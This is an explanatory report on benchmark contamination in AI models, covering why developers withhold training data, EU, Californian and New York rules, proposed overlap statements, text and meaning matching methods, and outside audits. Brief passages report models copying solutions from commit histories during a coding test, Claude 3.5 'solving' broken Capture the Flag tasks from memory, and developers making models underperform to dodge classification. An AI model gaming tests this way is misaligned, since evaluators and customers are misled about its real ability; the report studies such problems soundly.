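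The leading labs plausibly have better tests than the ones they publish, since a company that misjudged which version of its model was best would waste a great deal of money. But a test with little noise can still be contaminated, because contamination pushes every run in the same direction. Better tests also help only the people who see the results. Lambert advises everyone else to run their own evaluations for decisions that matter, but a full run of a modern agent suite can cost more than $100,000. Most readers of a launch table will not spend that, so they have to rely on the scores the developer chose to publish.

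### What the training tasks are worth

The most obvious reason to keep post-training data secret is that it has become expensive. Early benchmark questions came from the internet, later ones from graduate students and professors, and the newest from experienced professionals. Lambert cites GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional work whose task writers average 14 years of experience, and APEX, whose experts have worked for at least seven years at firms such as Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. He calls expert task-writing the new cost centre. Anyone who wants training tasks of the same quality has to hire similar experts.

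Vendors now write tasks, build the environments in which agents attempt them, and sell both to AI labs. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. A vendor can sell the same environment to one customer for training and to another for evaluation.

A rival who could download a developer's RL tasks would save the money and months it took to write them. As a rough estimate, the 105,000 or so RL prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning models would cost between $32 million and $105 million at the $300 to $1,000 that Epoch AI paid for each FrontierMath problem. Most RL prompts are much cheaper than that, and Olmo 3's came largely from existing collections. Still, the total is not trivial compared with the $400 million that a Bloomberg analyst quoted by Bao gives as the upper end for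 a single frontier training run.

So the commercial value of the tasks is a good reason to keep them private, but it doesn't justify withholding how many of them match a test. If a developer reported that 12 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified had a match in its RL data, a competitor would learn nothing useful about the other 100,000 prompts. More detailed figures could reveal a little more. For example, high overlap with several legal benchmarks would suggest that the company had been buying legal tasks. But companies usually advertise the fields in which they have improved, so competitors would learn little from this.

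### The other reasons for secrecy

Contracts can also limit what developers disclose. A vendor that sells one environment to several labs could lose those sales if any lab published it, so it has good reason to demand confidentiality. In the FrontierMath case, Epoch AI's contract stopped it from telling its own contributors who was paying for the benchmark. A similar clause could prevent a developer from publishing the tasks it bought or even naming the vendor. The developer could still report how many matches it found with test items, unless the contract forbade any statement about the data. The harder problem is that the developer's search may miss a test item that one of the vendor's writers has reworded.

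Copyright is a stronger objection to disclosure, at least for pretraining data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that publishes its corpus could be distributing copyrighted works, and would certainly be giving their owners a searchable list of them.

Publishing overlap figures carries some legal risk too. Zhang and colleagues found that many matches between several benchmarks and The Pile, an open collection of training text, were not leaked questions. Matches with NarrativeQA, a reading test, included a passage from a book, and matches with CivilComments, a collection of readers' comments, came from news articles. If a developer reported high overlap with a benchmark built on books or newspapers, a lawyer could use the figure as evidence that those texts were in the corpus. The risk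 is much smaller for RL prompts in mathematics and programming, where the matching text is usually a problem. A company worried about lawsuits could therefore publish figures only for post-training, the stage readers know least about.

Some post-training data would be dangerous to release. A developer that teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons needs examples of such requests, and one that teaches it to resist jailbreaks needs thousands of working jailbreaks. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of its scale for cyber capability, so tasks that train a model to find and exploit security flaws deserve the same caution. Developers also have good reason to withhold conversations with users, who did not write them for publication. These reasons do not apply to data on competition mathematics or repairs to open-source software, and publishing a count of the test items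 that appear in the dangerous data would not help an attacker.

Unlike the other reasons, the work of keeping track of training data discourages developers from publishing figures more than from publishing data. A developer that releases its data can let others search it, as the Allen Institute in effect did, but one that publishes a figure has to know what it trained on. Zhang and colleagues point out that models go through several stages with separate datasets, and suspect that companies do not always have good records of this. Teams add and drop data mid-run, start from earlier versions of a model, and train on text that other models wrote. If a benchmark leaked into one of those other models, the new model's data may contain no matching text.

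The search takes little computing, and most of the work is record-keeping. The burden of keeping records was a fair excuse when the field was young. It is less convincing from companies that now keep close control over their most capable models, and OpenAI could not have made its statements about its jailbreak tests without knowing which attackers had supplied training data. A developer with incomplete records could also publish a figure for the datasets it can account for and name the others.

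Another reason, which developers do not give, is that an honest figure can only hurt the first company to publish it. Suppose two companies have models that would each score 70% on a clean benchmark and 72.5% after the same leak. If one company finds the leak and reports the lower score, it drops 2.5 points behind a competitor whose model is no better but who never searched and so has nothing to report. According to Bao, customers often choose between models mainly by their benchmark scores, so the company that reports the leak can lose sales.

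Withholding training data also harms developers, including those who did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite the accusations that OpenAI cheated with o3 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI denied the accusations. Because outsiders had neither the training data nor a credible account of it, they could not confirm the accusations, and OpenAI had no good way to disprove them.

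## What do laws and official standards require?

A law could require every developer to publish figures on the overlap between training data and benchmarks at the same time, so that no developer would be penalized for going first. None of the main laws and standards in Europe and the United States requires this. The European Union and California require developers to publish descriptions of their training data, but the required descriptions are too general for anyone to use them to check a benchmark score. EU regulators receive more detailed information in confidence.

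| Instrument | Does it reach RL prompts? | Detail about training data | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Yes | General descriptions, broad size ranges | Everyone | In force; fines possible since August |
| EU technical documentation | Very probably | Origin, selection, filtering and number of data points | Authorities, on request | In force; fines possible since August |
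| California AB 2013 | Yes, in general terms | High-level summary on twelve topics | Everyone | In force; under challenge in court |
| California SB 53 | No | None | Public and state officials | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None | Public and state officials | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No | None | Readers of a tester's report | Voluntary draft |

### The EU's public summary

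Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes all the leading language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover all stages of training, including post-training. RL prompts are therefore within its scope, but how much a provider must disclose about them depends on where they came from.

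| Origin of an RL prompt | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| A large public dataset | The dataset's name and a link |
| A smaller public dataset | A general description of such datasets |
| A vendor | The dataset's name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| People the developer hired | A narrative description |
| Another AI model | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise some information about it |
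| Users of the developer's products | Whether it used such data, and from which products |

A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the developer used. For a developer that trained on 6 trillion tokens of public text, about the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, the threshold would be 180 billion tokens. All the post-training data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning model come to about 4.4 gigabytes, or roughly 1 billion tokens, so a developer could use the same data without naming any of the datasets. The template also has only three boxes for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

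Suppose a developer bought programming tasks from a vendor, and 50 of them were reworded problems from SWE-bench Verified. The developer could fill in the form accurately by stating that it had obtained private text datasets containing programming tasks, and readers of the form would not learn of the overlap.

This is mostly because of the summary's purpose. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, present the summary as a way for copyright holders and others to enforce their rights. For that purpose, a publisher mainly needs to know whether a developer collected text from its website, and the template does require a list of the most heavily used web domains. An overlap check requires knowing whether particular test items were in the training data. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will supervise the summaries without "checks whether specific content has been used or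 not" in training, which rules out searching for test items.

The notice also mentions research as one of the summary's benefits, including critical study of a model's limitations. But it balances transparency against trade secrets, and it treats exactly how developers select and prepare their data as confidential. The template's section on data processing covers only copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, so it has no field for decontamination. Developers may still add an overlap figure in an optional comment box.

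### Enforcement so far

Developers have had to publish a summary of training content for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older ones. The AI Office could not penalize developers who ignored this duty in the first year, and many ignored it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. They devised 242 measures of a summary's quality, based on the template's sections and its purpose of helping people exercise their rights, and even a summary that met all of them would tell a reader little about benchmarks.

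Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

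Those requests focused on other subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers who had not published the training-data form. It also reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about protection against theft, monitoring after release and the access they give to outside evaluators. Security was also the main subject in the autumn, when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Nothing reported so far suggests that the AI Office has asked a company about train-test overlap.

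### What EU regulators can see in confidence

Article 53 also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must describe the data used for training and testing, including their origin, the number of data points, and how the developer selected and filtered them. Decontamination is a kind of filtering, so a developer that does it should have to explain its method. But the annex does not require developers to compare the training data with the test data or count the matches.

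The Act requires additional information in the documentation for models with systemic risk, its term for models capable or influential enough to threaten, for example, public health or security across the EU. Their developers must include evaluation results and explain how they identify the limitations of their evaluations. Overlap is one such limitation, so the AI Office has a reasonable basis for asking about it. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still publish the summary.

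A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Developers who do not follow the code must show compliance in another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter provides a form for the technical documentation, which goes to the authorities rather than to people reading the benchmark scores published at a model's launch. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and covers tests of the dangers they pose rather than the scores that developers advertise.

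If the documentation does not show whether the training data overlaps with a benchmark, Article 91 allows the Commission to request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission could ask how many of the benchmark's items appear in the RL data, and fine the developer for a false or misleading answer. But the developer could argue that this number is irrelevant to its duties, because the Act does not forbid publishing an inflated score. That objection would be weaker for a model with systemic risk, because its developer has to document evaluation results and their limitations.

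The Commission can also test a model itself. Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts and access the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code, but does not mention training data. Experts who had only the model would have to rely on the detection methods discussed earlier, which are weak for post-training data.

Article 74 of the Act, in the Council of the European Union's text of the law as adopted, gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems where their tasks require it. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment. An authority with both the training data and the test data could search for overlap itself. The rules for general-purpose models contain no equivalent right, even though their benchmark scores attract the most attention.

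None of this would directly help the public, because the authorities must keep the information they receive confidential. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to some information from its developer. Under Annex XII of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes the type of training data. That is too general to check whether the data overlaps with a benchmark, and the developer can withhold trade secrets.

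The Commission could require the confidential documentation to report overlap between training data and each benchmark without a new law, because Article 53 allows it to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops. The Commission also wrote the public template and has promised to review it where necessary. A public overlap figure would be harder to justify, since the Act calls for a summary that is not technically detailed.

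### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use. As quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the law requires them to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used in development, covering at least twelve topics. The topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

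The statute counts fine-tuning as training, so a summary should cover fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data. One of the twelve topics is cleaning and processing, where a developer might mention that it removed test items. But the law does not require it to name the benchmarks, describe the search or report how many matches it found. "Licensed and synthetic mathematics problems" could be a fair high-level description of an RL dataset even if the dataset contained half of the AIME problems.

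Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 to challenge even this modest duty. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), xAI argues in part that the information is a trade secret and that the state should not be able to make the company disclose even basic facts about its data. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

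A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) cautions that this did not settle whether the law is constitutional, because the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July the Knight Institute and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed briefs supporting the state. CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

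The result matters for any future law that requires companies to report overlap between training data and benchmark test items. The trade-secret argument should be weaker against a requirement to disclose only the number of matching items than against one to describe datasets. The First Amendment argument is harder to avoid because it concerns whether the government can make a company speak at all, and a required overlap statement would also be compelled speech.

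### The frontier safety laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to explain how they manage the risk of catastrophes, but not to disclose what data they trained on. SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

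New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, thought the RAISE Act was too vague for the obligations it imposed, so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law more closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, the changes cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk-management documents and reporting safety incidents.

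Overlap can still affect the documents these laws require. If a developer trained a model on the prompts from a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, the model would look safer than it is. Training on questions from a test of dangerous knowledge would make it look more dangerous than it is. An official who reads a risk assessment therefore has the same reason as a customer to ask about overlap, and in New York has a better chance of getting an answer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. The office might require overlap figures for safety tests, but it would struggle to justify requiring them for a school mathematics benchmark, which is hard to connect to catastrophic risk.

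### NIST's guidance for testers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance. It published a draft on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, and used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) to invite comments until 31 March 2026. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

The draft addresses the people who run tests. According to a comment from Princeton University, its first two practices are to define what an evaluation is for and to choose benchmarks that suit that purpose. These practices could lead a tester to avoid a benchmark that models have probably seen, but they can't make a developer disclose its training data. A tester outside the company could follow every recommendation and still not know whether the benchmark's items were among the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

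Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, offers better statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in a score. It demonstrates them on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. These methods help with noise, but a narrower margin of error makes a contaminated score look more trustworthy without correcting it.

International guidance has a similar gap. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It also mostly leaves tests of AI agents to other documents, including NIST's draft.

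### Regulators' own use of benchmarks

The EU may use benchmark scores to decide which AI models face stricter rules, so it has a direct interest in whether they are reliable. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can assess with benchmarks among other tools. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, and Annex XIII includes benchmarks among the criteria it must consider. A recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya adds that benchmarks should supplement the computing threshold.

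*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study written for the European Commission's research service, suggests testing each model on a set of benchmarks and combining the results into one weighted score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A model would count as highly capable if its combined score reached that of a reference model. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a reference model. It does not represent the Commission's position.

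Their possible set of benchmarks includes GPQA Diamond, the hardest problems from MATH, HumanEval and part of SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders have since found or strongly suspected that released models were exposed to three of these four. Combining benchmarks limits the effect of a single leak. If four benchmarks have equal weight, a leak that adds 10 points to one raises the combined score by 2.5 points. But leaks in several benchmarks would add up, and the same public repositories can be the source of them all.

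If the reference model were contaminated instead, the threshold would be too high. For example, if that model scored 60 on the combined measure but would have scored 57 without leaks, the threshold would be 3 points too high. A new model with the same real ability and clean training data would fall below the threshold and escape the stricter rules. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks every six months and suggest that private ones could reduce the risk of contamination.

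The rules focus more on developers who make a model underperform to avoid classification than on those who inflate its scores. A company near the classification threshold has no reason to disclose in its advertising that leaked benchmark data raised its model's score. When dealing with the AI Office, however, it would have every reason to measure the leak's effect carefully, because the leak would be evidence that the model is less capable than it looks.

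## What would a published overlap statement fix?

No law requires developers to report train-test overlap, but they could do so voluntarily. Zhang and colleagues propose that any developer that publishes a score on a public test also publish either its training data or figures for how much of the test that data contained. The developer would choose how to measure the overlap and would measure it only for the benchmarks whose results it reports.

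Publishing an overlap statement can be compared with the norm in statistics of publishing confidence intervals with results. A confidence interval covers chance, which can push a score up or down, while overlap usually pushes it up. A reader who sees a score of 72.4% on 500 items can work out a 95% margin of about 4 points, but only the developer can count the test items in its private training data. Readers therefore lose more when a developer leaves out the overlap than when it leaves out a confidence interval, and they have more trouble catching a false overlap figure.

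AI researchers often leave out confidence intervals too, which is a bad sign for a norm modelled on reporting them. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A model statement

The table shows what a statement for one benchmark could contain. The benchmark and all the numbers are invented.

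| Line | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 500 public items |
| Training stages searched | Pretraining, by text only; all post-training data, by text and by meaning |
| Text matching | An item matches if at least half of its words lie in eight-word sequences that also occur in the training data |
| Matching by meaning | A judge model compares each item with the 100 most similar training examples |
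| Items matched | 60 of 500 (12%): 14 by text and 46 more by meaning |
| Score on all items | 72.4% |
| Score on the 440 unmatched items | 70.0% |
| Use in development | The team compared model versions on this benchmark every week |
| Data not searched | RL environments from two suppliers, about 9% of RL prompts |

Zhang and colleagues ask only for an overlap figure for each test and a clear description of the method. The lines on development and unsearched data go further. Without them, readers would not know that the team had tuned the model toward the benchmark or that the 12% might be too low. If the suppliers' environments contained another 20 of the items, the true share would be 16%.

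An overlap statement needs to say which training stages were checked because a published analysis may cover only pretraining data, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4. Alibaba's analysis of Qwen2 and Writer's analysis of Palmyra X also covered post-training data, so companies can evidently check it.

The two scores differ by 2.4 points. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit et al., 2024) calls this difference the estimated performance gain. It implies that the model got 54 of the 60 matched items right, or 90%. With so few matched items, chance could change the difference by about 1 point either way.

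### Matching by text

Most developers search for shared n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Suppose a test item reads: "A train travels 60 miles in 40 minutes. What is its average speed in miles per hour?" The search program converts the text to lowercase and removes the punctuation, which leaves 17 words, and then lists every n-gram. With *n* = 3 there are 15, from "a train travels" to "miles per hour". The program does the same for the training data and marks the n-grams that occur in both. It then calculates the share of the item's words that fall within a marked n-gram. If that share reaches a threshold, the item counts as matched.

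The next table gives that share for three invented training examples.

| Training example | *n* = 3 | *n* = 8 | *n* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem with "forty" instead of "40" | 94% | 59% | 0% |
| A locomotive needs two-thirds of an hour to cover 60 miles. How fast is it going? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A boat crosses an 18-mile lake in 3 hours. What is its average speed in miles per hour? | 53% | 53% | 0% |

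The locomotive problem rewords the test item and has the same answer, but the program misses it at every setting. The boat problem is a different problem that ends with the same stock question. With *n* = 8 and a threshold of 50%, the program would wrongly count it as a match. With *n* = 13, the program would correctly reject the boat problem but also miss the near-copy, because one changed word leaves no run of 13 words intact.

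Stock phrases can be long enough to produce false matches even at *n* = 13. Zhang and colleagues found one of 14 words in questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test: "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". To avoid this problem, Apple ignored any phrase that passed a "common-usage" threshold of 1,000.

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring text matches on 13 benchmarks and seven models. They judged each method by whether the models did unusually well on the items it flagged. Methods missed important matches when they set *n* above 8 or ignored sequences that occurred only once in the training data. The best method overall counted only the longest shared run in each item, so scattered fragments from unrelated documents could not add up to a match. It can also skip a few mismatched words. In the example, allowing one skipped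 word would extend the near-copy's match to almost the whole item and leave the boat problem at 53%.

### Matching by meaning

A developer can find reworded items with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program compares each test item with every training example and keeps the closest matches. The developer then uses a language model to check whether learning to solve the training example in each pair would be enough to solve the test item. This step is necessary because similar texts can pose different problems. Even among the most similar pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data, between 15% and 40% were not duplicates.

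They also ran published text filters on the pairs they had confirmed as duplicates. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4 did best, catching only 6.5% of the pairs involving problems from Codeforces. Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 caught less than 1%. Together, the filters caught 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of those for the Python benchmark MBPP. These rates probably somewhat understate how well text filters work, since the Olmo team had already filtered the data and may have removed the easiest matches. Still, a developer that searched only by text could honestly report almost no overlap.

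A large company can manage the computation. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded only 1% of the pretraining data. At their speed, embedding all of it would take roughly half a year on eight processors, or about two days on 800. Judging 100 candidates per item from each of five datasets would also take 250,000 comparisons for a 500-item benchmark.

Errors are a bigger problem. When the researchers checked their judge model against their own labels, it had marked up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. At that rate, an item with no real duplicate would get about five false ones among 100 candidates, and almost every item in a benchmark would seem to have a match. The researchers therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. The judge also missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

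The developer also has to decide what counts as the same problem. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs, the problem statements were different and only the algorithm was the same. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The researchers matched it with an exercise to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list, because the same standard method solves both. A programming teacher would consider the second exercise good preparation for the first rather than a leak.

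By this broad definition, 76% of the Codeforces problems and every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate in Olmo 3's data. A statement that reported MBPP as 100% matched would be useless for comparison, because no unmatched items would be left to score. A statement would be more informative if it reported copies, rewordings and shared methods separately, and gave a score for the items that remain after removing each kind.

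### The score on unmatched items

The difference between the two scores can overstate the effect of overlap, because the matched items may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, possibly because people copy and reuse simple problems more often. The company in the invented statement could check for this by testing an older model that had not trained on the matched items. If that model scored 80% on the 60 matched items and 70% on the rest, difficulty would explain about half of the 20-point gap in the statement.

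The share of matched items is even less informative by itself. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that people typed into Google, overlapped with the pretraining data, but that the overlap had almost no effect on the score. A reader who saw only the 52% figure would have distrusted a score that was probably fine.

Meta followed Singh and colleagues in choosing, for each benchmark, the threshold that gave the largest statistically significant gain. This rule stops a developer from choosing a threshold that hides the problem, although taking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect a little. The rule also needs enough clean items. On some tests, including the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the eight-token search matched so many items that Meta could not get a good estimate.

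The difference between the score on all items and the score on unmatched items can also badly understate the effect of overlap. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of the MuSR mysteries, accuracy rose by more than 21 points on both halves. An accurate overlap statement would have shown 87.6% on all items and 87.3% on unmatched ones, and readers would have concluded that the overlap added only 0.3 points.

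The researchers recommend that testers also report a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the MuSR score jumped and the score on a good control did not, readers would have reason to suspect that the gain was narrow. A control would make the statement more useful, but the researchers' own experiments showed that good controls are hard to find.

### Whether readers can rely on the figures

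The developer does the search and reports the result, so readers have to take its word for it. It can look good without lying by choosing a method that finds little. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers underestimated the effect of contamination in many prominent releases, probably because their searches missed matches.

Companies also measure overlap differently, so two companies with identical training data could honestly publish quite different figures. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each test item and looked for them in the training data. If a third of the possible strings in an item appeared there, this check would still miss the item about 30% of the time. Meta would have scored the same item by the share of its tokens that fell within eight-token matches with the training data.

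Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this with a shared protocol. An outside group would publish the tests and a search program, which each company would run on its own training data so that the data never left the company. Each company would send back separate overlap scores for each test item's question and answer, and the outside group would publish the totals. The program looked for 13-token sequences that appeared in both the tests and the training data. It counted an item as a likely overlap only if these sequences covered at least 80% of the tokens in both its question and its answer.

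The design was workable. The company Writer ran the program on its pretraining and instruction-tuning data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets. Almost all the companies involved were willing to share scores for individual items without identifying them, and one was willing to share the matching text itself. The effort failed for lack of incentives, since a company that joined would have done extra work to publish a number that its competitors could leave out.

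Even if every company had taken part, the protocol would have missed nearly all reworded items because it searched only for matching text, and outsiders could not have confirmed that a company had run the program on all of its data. Zhang and colleagues accept that current search methods are limited but argue that methods without access to the data are far more so. Their argument is fair for post-training data, where even the best detectors did little better than guessing in realistic tests.

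Publishing a specific figure also gives outsiders a claim they can disprove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the figures with detection methods, canary strings and new test sets. If the statement listed the test items that had no match in the training data, a model reciting even one of them at length would show that the search had missed something. Testers can also use broken tasks, which a model should not be able to solve legitimately. After Anthropic reported a breakthrough on hacking exercises known as Capture the Flag, the research organisation Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" broken ones by recalling memorized answers.

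Such spot checks would catch a false claim about heavy copying in pretraining more easily than one about RL prompts, because RL leaves little trace of the questions used in training. They make it risky to publish the crudest false statements, but they can't confirm that a statement is true.

Spot checks don't address the lack of incentives, but a November 2026 proposal might. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, any steps taken to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the score on that part would appear beside the main one.

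If the main leaderboards adopted this rule, every company would have to comply at the same time, so none would be at a disadvantage for going first. Large customers could also apply pressure by asking for an overlap statement before signing a contract. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model.

The rule is mainly about the quality of the benchmark, however, and a leaderboard could satisfy it with leakage checks that never examine the training data. It would work best if the audit trail had to include the developer's overlap statement. Leaderboards also have no control over the scores companies publish in their announcements. Ganhotra wants the rule to cover internal benchmarks as well, and cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reported 73.1% on an internal coding test and disclosed nothing about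 the test's contents. An overlap figure for that test would mean little to readers who don't know what the questions are.

### Errors outside the training data

A score can mislead even if the training data contains none of the test, most obviously because some test items are faulty. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Overly strict tests and misleading task descriptions make a model look worse than it is, while tests that barely check the requested feature make it look better.

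The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would have scored only about 70% on those alone. At least 10 of the top model's 80 points would then have come from broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. An overlap statement could help only with the points that came from memory.

A model can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past code changes. A developer could have searched all its training data and correctly reported no overlap, and the score would still have been inflated.

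Two honest scores may still not be comparable, because the companies may have used different harnesses, time limits or numbers of attempts. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gives every model the same simple harness, a command line with no special tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may underrate a model whose developer trained it to work with other tools. A developer could easily add its test settings to an overlap statement, though readers would still have to guess how much those settings affected the score.

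The hardest error to correct occurs when a benchmark does not measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only about half of all the papers gave any evidence that the test was a valid measure of that ability, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

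Bean and colleagues use AIME to illustrate the problem. Students take the exam without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high AIME score would therefore not predict how well a model handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers. Even if a developer proved that no AIME problem had entered its training data, a customer who needed a model for engineering calculations would learn little from the score.

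## Could an auditor check the data without making it public?

A published overlap statement depends on the developer's own search. An outside auditor bound by confidentiality could do the search instead and publish only the result. This would remove much of the reason for secrecy, because competitors would never see the data.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. An overlap check has this problem whenever the auditor must keep the test items secret from the developer. Public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified are easier to check because only the training data is secret.

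### A search on the developer's premises

In the simplest design, an accredited auditor works on the developer's computers. The two sides first publish the list of benchmarks, the training stages and the matching rules, so that neither can change them after seeing the result. The developer then provides an inventory of its datasets and RL environments, and a machine that can read them but cannot send anything out. The auditor searches by text and by meaning, reads the closest pairs and decides which are real matches. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft report but may not change the counts. The auditor then publishes the results as an overlap statement.

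Companies already let outsiders see confidential material on similar terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the example of mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential files but stays out of decisions that the files could influence. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) points out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data. An auditor on the premises can also ask staff which benchmarks they used to choose between model versions.

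No outside auditor appears to have published a check for benchmark overlap in a company's private post-training data. The nearest precedent is a demonstration by the research group EleutherAI and OpenMined, which makes software for analysing private data. According to EleutherAI's *third party evals*, an outside evaluator wanted to know whether a private training set of more than 200,000 documents contained information about three biological agents. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on mock data with the same structure. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real data, inspected the roughly 60 documents the program flagged and released only a summary.

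The search found only 57% of the relevant documents on influenza, and only 21% of the documents it flagged for that term were relevant. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure a method's accuracy before they use it on data they cannot see. An auditor checking for overlap with a benchmark could test a search by planting reworded test items in a copy of the data and counting how many it finds.

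### Commitment by hash

An auditor who arrives a year after training needs to know that nobody has edited the records since. A cryptographic hash function can provide this assurance by turning a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

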